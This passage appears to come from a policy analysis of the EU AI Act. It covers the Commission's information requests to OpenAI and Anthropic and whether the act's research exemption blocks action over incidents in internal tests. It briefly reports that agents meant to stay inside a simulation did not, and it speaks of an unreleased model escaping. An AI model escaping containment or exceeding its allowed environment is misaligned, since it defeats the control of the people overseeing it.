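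The European Commission has a purpose-built law but has moved more slowly. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that OpenAI and Anthropic at first gave the Commission documents voluntarily. The Commission judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information about security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor use of their models. As of December 6, it was still assessing the replies, a spokesperson confirmed in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Formal investigations could open in December or slip to January.

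The outcome may depend on the AI Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, which does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Lawyers argue that the exemption prevents the Commission from acting on both companies' incidents, because they happened during internal tests. The exception for real-world testing probably doesn't help the Commission much, since the act describes such testing as something a company does on purpose to collect data, and these agents were supposed to stay inside a simulation.

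The Commission can reasonably reply that the act requires developers of the largest models to reduce risks from development as well as from use, and that this duty would mean little if everything before release were exempt. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. This argument is easier to make about a company that already sells its models in Europe, as both of these companies do, than about one that has released nothing.

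European legislators exempted research because they wanted the law to control what reaches the public and leave scientists free. Opponents of suppression give much the same reason. The first serious incidents under the act then happened during research. If the lawyers are right about the exemption, the Commission can fine a company for failing to manage the risks of a model it sells, but not for letting an unreleased model escape.
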